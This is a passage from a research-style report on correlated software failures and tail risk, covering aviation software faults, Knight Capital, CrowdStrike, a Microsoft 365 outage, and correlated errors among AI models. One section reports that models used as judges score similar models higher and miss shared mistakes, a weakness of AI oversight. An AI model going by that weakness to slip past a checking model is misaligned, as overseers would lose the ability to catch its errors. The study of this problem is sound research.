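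The FAA's projected crashes would have killed about 190 people each. An accident database would therefore list 2,900 deaths from one fault as 15 separate air disasters, and the worst accident on record would be no more severe. Such faults make accidents more frequent, so they support the idea that software has a heavier tail only if a forecaster counts all the harm from one fault as a single loss. Counting this way is reasonable for a manufacturer, which may have to pay for every crash. Forecasters face the same choice with the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, but here the accidents are months apart.

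### Whether the software caused the crashes

In the MAX crashes, which many people describe as caused by software, MCAS largely did what Boeing had designed it to do. It received a reading that indicated a dangerous angle and pushed the nose down. Boeing and the FAA both reviewed the aircraft's certification after the first crash and found no violation of the rules. The House committee took the crashes of a "compliant airplane" as proof that the rules were flawed. But it also found that MCAS had not met Boeing's own design requirements, so whether the system worked as specified is open to dispute. The committee rejected the idea of a single cause and blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the FAA.

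On a strict definition, software causes an accident only when it departs from its specification. If Leveson is right that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes, this definition excludes most of them. Leveson also argues that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, citing the Therac-20 and Therac-25. The strict definition fits even the Therac-25 poorly. Its program contained coding errors, but an FDA reviewer complained of an apparent lack of documented specifications, so there was little for the program to depart from.

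A looser test is whether different software would have prevented the accident. The MAX crashes meet this test, since MCAS could have been designed to compare the two sensors or to activate only once. But working sensors would also have prevented the crashes, and better-informed pilots might have. Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because a trained pilot was part of the system. In a database that allows only one cause per accident, the same crash could be filed under equipment, crew or software.

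To forecast severity, it is more useful to ask which causes were present in every unit. The faulty Lion Air sensor came from one repair shop in Florida, and one captain left the remedy out of the log. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight. But MCAS had the same design in all 387 aircraft, and replacing a sensor or retraining a crew would not have changed it. The design was therefore a shared fault, whether or not any programmer made a mistake.

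### The Airbus A320 recall

In late 2025 Airbus removed a software version from a much larger fleet before anyone had died. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and 4 cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to US investigators' preliminary findings in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, says the dive lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred during a switch between two flight-control computers called ELACs.

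On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its alert to airlines that day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected only one type of ELAC running one software version, L104. In the worst case, the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down) could move on their own and overstress the aircraft's structure. Unlike a broken sensor, a solar flare can raise the risk on many aircraft during the same hours, though the data would still have to be corrupted on each aircraft separately.

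Airlines had to reinstall the previous version, or fit computers that already had it, before each aircraft's next flight. The work took about three hours. European and American regulators made the change compulsory the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the labour cost at $255 per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change.

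| | Therac-25 | Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the fault | 11 | 387 at the second crash | about 6,000 |
| Accidents before anyone identified the software (k) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Further accidents before removal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Time from first accident to removal from normal use | 20 months | 4½ months | 1 month |
| Deaths | 3 | 346 | 0 |

If all 6,000 A320s were in use, they accumulated over 500 aircraft-years in the month between the JetBlue incident and 1 December, more than four times as many as the MAX fleet did between its two crashes. A fault as dangerous as the one in MCAS could easily have caused a crash in that month.

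Airbus could act quickly because an earlier, unaffected version of the software already existed, whereas Boeing had to redesign MCAS. In the Airbus case, regulators also acted before they were sure of the cause. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident. Asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, its administrator told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause, but later wrote that it had known of MCAS's role. Airbus was also lucky that the first failure to draw attention to its fault caused slight injuries to 22 people, whereas the first 737 MAX crash killed 189.

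## Faults that do their damage within hours: Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365

Regulators had 132 days after the first 737 MAX crash to ground the fleet before the second. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes while its engineers were trying to stop the losses. When a fault does its damage this fast, nobody can investigate one accident before the next one happens, and the size of the loss depends largely on how soon the staff on duty work out what to switch off.

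### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the accident. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC describes an order router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. SMARS filled each customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to trading venues.

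The fault was seven years old. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have sent child orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

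In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

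Knight had a warning that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, one of its internal systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 per second. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

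Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Airbus had made its A320s safe by going back to the previous version of the software, but Knight's previous version contained the fault. It had done no harm before 1 August only because nothing had activated Power Peg.

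The accident is therefore a poor example of a fleet-wide fault. When the market opened, only one of the eight servers could fail in this way, because it lacked the new code. If all eight had run the new code, they would have traded normally all day. The fault spread to the other seven only when the engineers tried to remove it, and the SEC does not say how much of the loss came after that point.

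Knight's failure is a much better example of speed. The formula for slower faults, N × r × T, works here if we count unwanted trades instead of accidents. At first N was a single server and T was under an hour, but r was so high that the total still reached millions. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If the loss grew steadily, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

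Knight put trades that it could not match to a customer's order into a holding account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight's unwanted position grew by more than $2 million a second on average, so a connected limit could have stopped the router almost at once, earlier than any person could have. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a monitoring tool that did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the holding account when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from.

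A smaller accident ten months earlier had exposed a similar weakness. After a disaster-recovery exercise in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of its loss in August 2012. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

Some of the $460 million Knight lost went to other traders, so the figure overstates the loss to the economy as a whole, though it is a fair measure of severity for Knight or its insurer. Knight's orders moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some people on the other side got better prices than they otherwise would have, while others got worse ones. The firm then had serious capital problems and merged with a competitor in 2013. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million, in its first case under a rule that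 requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage involved millions of computers belonging to thousands of unrelated organisations. CrowdStrike is an American security company. Its main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on each customer's computers and looks for signs of attack. The company occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, but much more often it sends out small files of detection rules so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

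CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a sensor version released in February 2024, which added the ability to examine the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definition file listed 21 pieces of information that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

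On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. The next time Windows reported activity of this kind, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list instead, and crashed Windows.

When an ordinary program makes an invalid memory read, usually only that program stops. Part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read crashes the whole computer. Security companies put software there because it can monitor and block more. CrowdStrike's driver also loads early during start-up, so that it is running before any malicious program can start. This made recovery much harder, because when a computer restarted, the driver loaded the same file and the computer usually crashed again before it could download a corrected one.

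CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | nothing compared the number of values defined with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | all had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test of the new rule category | used a test rule designed to match any value |
| First live uses of the new rules | also had a wildcard in the 21st position |
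| Automatic validation of the new file | assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| The sensor itself | did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

The fault got past all of these tests because each one had a wildcard in the position where the fault lay. The validation program missed it too, because it checked new files against the definition file, which was itself wrong about the sensor. The checks had a common-mode failure, much like Ariane 5's two guidance units. The missing comparison was easy to add, and CrowdStrike developed a patch for it on the day of the outage.

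The technical explanation is well supported, even though it comes from the company responsible, which had a reputation to protect. Microsoft had already published its own analysis of the crashes, and CrowdStrike released details from a crashed computer's memory that show the invalid read.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its preliminary review. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use. Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages only after the incident.

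Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. On many of these, somebody had to start Windows in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, this could also require a long recovery key, which some organisations kept on servers that had crashed too. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online. This was close to normal, since the number online usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

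The most widely quoted estimate of the loss is $5.4 billion. It comes from Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, and covers only the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. If the estimate is right, the total for all the organisations affected must be higher. The $5.4 billion is almost 12 times Knight's loss, but it comes to only about $600 for each of the 8.5 million computers, whereas Knight lost nearly $60 million per server.

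Very few of those computers could have caused a billion-dollar loss alone, and the loss became extreme only because millions of them crashed together. This is the clearest evidence that shared software can make an accident more severe. The computers had the same fault, a single file triggered it, and CrowdStrike's update service delivered that file to all of them in little more than an hour. The failures are one event on any reasonable way of counting, whereas the result for the 737 MAX depends on whether a forecaster counts two crashes or one faulty design.

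Because attackers move quickly, CrowdStrike's customers had chosen a product that could change all their computers at once. The update service that normally protected them from new attacks sent out the update that triggered the failure.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

The fault behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had been in use around the world for more than three months, and no change released that day set it off. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows on Microsoft 365's network gateway servers. These servers receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as Exchange Online, the e-mail system. The defect was specific to the configuration used on these servers, so ordinary Windows computers did not have it.

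Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes at length from Microsoft's preliminary report, issued five days earlier. A July update meant to fix another problem introduced the defect. Microsoft installed the update gradually over several weeks and saw no trouble because nothing triggered the defect. Under heavy load, the defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and if too many tasks need the same lock, they end up waiting for one another. Requests piled up until the server stopped responding.

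A Microsoft executive said that newer servers were more vulnerable because they had more processor cores (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*). Microsoft had tested the update in its laboratory on machines with fewer cores and a different mix of traffic. The Ariane 5 engineers had made a similar mistake when they left the new rocket's trajectory out of their tests.

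Three conditions together triggered the defect on 12 November. Some of the gateway servers were out of service, which left more work for the rest; traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the gateway that Exchange Online used; and North American traffic was at its daily peak. The final report says that this combination was within normal operating limits and would not have disrupted a system without the defect. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report had put it at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated problem from the previous day.

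When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems automatically sent its traffic to servers that were still working. This is normally a sensible precaution, but here it raised the load on machines with the same defect. If 100 servers share a constant amount of traffic equally and 14 go out of service, each of the others carries about 16% more than usual. With 50 out, each carries twice as much, and with 80 out, five times as much. According to the preliminary report, more than 80% of the gateway servers became unresponsive in under two hours. Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into regional units partly to contain failures, but a separate problem kept those divisions from containing this failure.

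The outage was both a common-mode failure and a cascade. If only one server had had the defect, the others could have absorbed its traffic. The defect would probably have disabled only scattered servers, without bringing down the service, if the traffic had stayed where it was. There is some evidence for this from the hours after Teams traffic moved, about 15 hours before the outage. Isolated servers failed in some regions, but the service as a whole kept running until the cascade began when American usage peaked.

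Microsoft even had the kind of diversity that N-version programming tries to provide. The preliminary report describes "two independent and heterogenous network gateway systems", and Teams could switch between them. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says that Exchange Online could not, "for scale reasons". So the alternative gateway did not help the service that needed it most, and Teams added to the load on the defective gateway by switching to it from the alternative. Teams chats and meetings still worked for most people.

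Load also slowed the recovery. Engineers restarted many servers, but waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Engineers took about three hours from the first alert to establish that total traffic had not risen and that the overload came from so many servers being unavailable. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were of little use because the change was months old. According to Office Watch, engineers began to restore the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia-Pacific and then Europe.

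Sources give different figures for how long the outage lasted. According to Microsoft's final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, users were affected for 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later, after monitoring the service and clearing delayed e-mail. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which relies on measurements of internet traffic, gives almost 18 hours, from 17:35 to about 11:20 UTC. The two figures are compatible if traffic fell sharply only once the cascade was well under way and looked normal again before the last customers had their service back. Microsoft's figure is the better measure of how long at least some users had trouble. Outsiders have to rely almost entirely on Microsoft for the cause, since traffic data cannot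 show what happened inside a server.

Within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to a count by the outage tracker Downdetector, cited by Spiker. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports of disruption at businesses, hospitals, police departments and schools, and in the Japanese government's computer systems. Some doctors could not send patients updates about changes to their medication. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage.

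The Microsoft failure is harder to forecast than CrowdStrike's. With an update service, a forecaster can see which computers could receive the same file on the same morning. On Microsoft's gateway, the failures spread the trigger, and nothing in three months of normal operation suggested that most of the servers could fail within two hours.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Microsoft 365, 2026 |
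|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | one server of eight, then others after the attempted repair | about 8.5 million computers | more than 80% of the gateway servers |
| Same fault? | no, until the attempted repair | yes | yes, but worse on newer servers |
| Same trigger? | yes, orders with the reused flag | yes, one file of detection rules | yes, heavy load, which each failure increased |
| Same moment? | no, one server first | nearly, the file was out for 78 minutes | nearly, in under two hours |
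| Time the fault was latent | about 7 years | about 5 months | more than 3 months |
| Duration | 45 minutes | 10 days until about 99% of sensors were back | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Loss in money | over $460 million | $5.4 billion, largest American companies only | no settled figure |

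## Software monoculture and correlated errors in AI models

The CrowdStrike outage spread widely because thousands of organisations had bought the same security product. Such reliance of many users on the same software, supplier or model is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Users of ordinary software can usually find out whether they share a product. With AI, checking for a shared product is not enough, because different models from competing companies may still make the same mistakes.

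### The argument about Windows

In 2002 two biologists wrote to *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that the dominance of one operating system made it easier to share data but also helped computer viruses to spread (ADTmag, *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, 2004). A year later seven computer security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, because nearly all end users' computers worldwide relied on one operating system and so had the same vulnerabilities. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, they thought that only avoiding a Windows monoculture could prevent "massive, cascading failures". The digital-rights group EDRi reported that they also asked governments to intervene, and that Geer's employer, the security company @stake, fired him over the report.

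An attacker who finds a fault in Windows can deliberately send the input that triggers it to every machine. In an accident, something has to deliver a triggering input unintentionally, as CrowdStrike's update service did. A monoculture with a latent fault can therefore run for years without an accident, even if one capable attacker could bring it down in a day.

Bruce Schneier, one of seven people who had made the argument against software monoculture, later described several flaws in it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that running two operating systems costs more than running one, and that a single system secured by experts is safer than two run by less expert staff. Two systems also provide very little diversity compared with a biological population, which has millions of different genomes. A network is mostly as secure as its weakest part, so adding a second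 system can make it less secure. Bradner (2004) estimated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one fault, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems to buy.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) prefer to keep the monoculture and add automated diversity, which varies technical details such as memory layout between copies so that an attack that works on one copy fails on another. This would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because both guidance units would still have calculated the same overly large number.

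Monoculture also has safety advantages. A product with many customers gets more use, so people find its faults sooner, and its supplier can afford more testing. One correction protects every customer, as it did when airlines changed the software on nearly 6,000 A320s within days. Ten separate products would limit how far each fault could reach, but would probably contain more faults in total.

### Why a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

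*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without any attack or outage. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, whose true value neither firm can observe. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or buys an algorithm's ranking from the only vendor. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including any mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available, and every candidate accepts.

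Suppose that there are three candidates and only one is worth hiring. Staff put this candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The example uses the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely for staff and 0.46 times as likely for the algorithm.) A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

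| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 43.7% chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44.2% if both rely on their staff. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the good candidate last, both firms miss that person. With separate rankings, the firm that hires second may still choose the good candidate if the first firm didn't.

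Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this outcome if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate ranked first on either list must on average be better than the one ranked second on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Both always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold when there are three candidates and evaluators see each candidate's true value plus normally distributed noise. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from it even though they share its mistakes.

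The losses in their examples are small. In one, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better by acting strategically on a shared ranking than by simply following it.

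This is weak evidence about severity, because a slight, steady loss of quality across many decisions is different from a catastrophe. The users' incentive is more relevant to AI accidents. Each user has good reason to choose the most accurate model available, even where users as a group would do better with a mixture of models.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, made the first measurements of what they call outcome homogenisation, which occurs when the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. Their measure is a ratio:

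homogenisation = observed rate at which all systems fail a person ÷ rate expected if the systems failed independently

If three systems each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, all three will fail one person in 1,000. If all three actually fail one person in 100, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 10. A ratio of 1 means that they all fail the same person as often as chance predicts.

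They trained sets of simple models to predict outcomes such as credit risk or health insurance. Models trained on the same sample of people generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples, although the error rates were almost identical, so accuracy figures alone would not have shown the difference. The comparison with separately trained models matters because a ratio above 1 does not prove that sharing caused the joint failures. Separately built systems also fail together on hard inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary programs. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Image classifiers built on a shared foundation model had less homogeneous failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected.

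*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models and, for multiple-choice tests, calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer to these questions ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random guessing, to 100%.

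Wrong answers are harder to catch when they are identical, because a user who compares them sees what looks like confirmation instead of a conflict showing that at least one is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Including weaker models may explain some of the vote's shortfall.

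Similar answers can also mean that both models are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would both be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer another 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.52. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, instead of only its top answer.

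Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. Hard questions do not seem to explain the trend, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on hard questions. Wrong answers in the tests' answer keys could explain part of it, because the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

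These results matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will tend to overlook those mistakes, as CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault in its sensor.

### Trading and forecasting

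In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used simulated trading rather than test questions. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and compared the remainders, which may include sensible responses to a trend as well as errors. Independent remainders would have a correlation of 0. If the remainders are correlated, the models' trades push the price the same way instead of cancelling out.

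If each of N models has a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, then

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, much as adding backups leaves the shared term βp unchanged in the beta-factor model. A single model had a variance of 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

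The correlation was higher between more capable models. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation among the 21 pairs, depending on how the researchers measured capability, and almost all of the evidence was for capability. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, but at most three or four pairs shared one, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues studied far more models and found that two from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Changing provider therefore probably reduces the correlation a little but leaves most of it in place.

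Ross and colleagues then let copies of a single model trade in a simulated market alongside traders who acted at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In another run, the AI traders received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower estimate. The pricing error in a market of only AI traders was then five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. Whether correlation helped or did harm therefore depended on the quality of the shared information. Because each market contained copies of only one model, the experiment does not show that different models would have failed together.

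Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro takes to mean that the three work almost like a single forecaster.

That number is much less striking than it looks, because the errors would be highly correlated even if the forecasts had nothing in common. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and a random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083. Two people who answered with random numbers would therefore have errors correlated at 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7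 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Human forecasters had shown a similar pattern across topics before ChatGPT existed, so the models may have learned it from human writing, but Spiro could compare only five topics.

### Why several suppliers may not provide independence

The models an organisation buys from three companies may all have been trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when a rare group is missing from a dataset used to train several models. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people contains none of them 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample may make the same mistake about the group, because the data does not show how its members differ from other people. Training again on the same sample does not help. A sample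 of about 4,600 people would reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%.

Buyers may also be unable to tell how closely two products are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) points out that the few firms supplying leading models depend on even fewer infrastructure suppliers. A single outage could therefore make two models unavailable even if they make quite different mistakes.

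Kim and colleagues simulated the effect of correlated errors on job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been unsuitable, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes such exclusion more likely. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Of the AI options, the latest models gave firms the best hires, even though their errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Giving up accuracy for diversity can therefore make outcomes worse.

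### Agreement on tests and joint failure in use

None of these studies measures how often AI systems in use fail together. The 60% agreement on HELM applies only to questions that both models got wrong. If two models each make a mistake in 1% of cases, both might be wrong in one case in 10,000 or in one case in 100, and the 60% figure would be compatible with either. Test questions also tend to be harder than routine work, and most of the models in the two 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier.

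A test also gives every model the same inputs by design. In practice, two hospitals could use models with the same blind spot but meet a case that exposes it a year apart, which would resemble the Therac-25 accidents more than the CrowdStrike outage. For many systems to fail on the same day, they have to receive the same input, such as a false news report that thousands of trading systems read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of failure "monoculture collapse" when it affects AI agents working together in one organisation. Whether it does any damage also depends on safeguards, such as a person who checks the answers or a limit on what the system can do.

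Joint failures could also be hard to notice. When CrowdStrike's update crashed a machine, the owner knew at once. Shelby warns that an AI model whose answers are getting worse still responds on time and in the right format, so monitoring built to detect outages shows no problem.

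## Whether correlation makes the tail heavier

Nobody has measured how often deployed AI systems fail together, but a forecaster can still calculate how joint failures would affect the severity of accidents. The calculation supports the claim that correlation makes extreme losses more likely. It does not show that correlation makes the tail heavier in every sense of the term, and under some conditions correlation makes very large losses less likely.

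### A fleet of 1,000 machines

Take 1,000 machines that each have a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year, and let every failure cost $1,000. If they fail independently, the fleet has one failure a year on average. Now suppose instead that every failure comes from a shared cause that disables the whole fleet. In most years nothing happens, and about once in 1,000 years all 1,000 machines fail, which also averages one failure a year. With N machines and a failure probability of p, the variance of the yearly number of failures is

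independent: N·p·(1 − p)

fully shared: N²·p·(1 − p)

| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.999 | 999 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 10^(−7), or 1 in 9 million | 10^(−3), or 1 in 1,000 |

Correlation leaves the average harm unchanged but concentrates it in rare, very bad years. Compared with the independent fleet, the fleet with a shared cause is more likely to have clusters of six or more failures and less likely to have smaller ones. It has a 99% chance of going ten years without a failure, so its record would probably look much better than the independent fleet's.

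Even a small fraction of failures with a shared cause makes the tail heavier. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each machine's failures comes from a cause that disables every machine, so the chance of ten or more failures is at least β × p, where p is each machine's chance of failing. If β is 1%, that minimum is 1 in 100,000, about 90 times the chance when failures are independent. If only one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, the chance is still roughly double the independent figure.

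Banks use a similar model for events that hit many business units at once. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes a version in which each unit has some losses of its own and some from common events. If two units have losses equally often, the correlation between their yearly numbers of losses equals the share of each unit's losses that comes from common events.

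That number alone does not determine the tail. Two fleets of 1,000 machines can both average one failure a year, with a variance of about 10 and an average correlation of 0.009 between pairs of machines, yet have very different chances of 100 or more failures in a year. If 0.9% of machine failures come from a cause that disables the whole fleet, that chance is about 9 in a million. If the machines instead sit in 100 separate groups of ten, and each group always fails as a whole, it is about 2 in 10^17.

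*Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of bank losses. One version linked the number of losses to their size with a Gaussian copula, a common way of modeling correlation that gives almost no weight to joint extremes. The average loss in the worst 0.005% of cases was essentially the same as with no link. The correlations measured between AI models are also averages, so they are weak evidence about how often very many systems would fail at once.

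### The exposure ceiling

However strongly failures are correlated, the total loss from one joint failure cannot exceed

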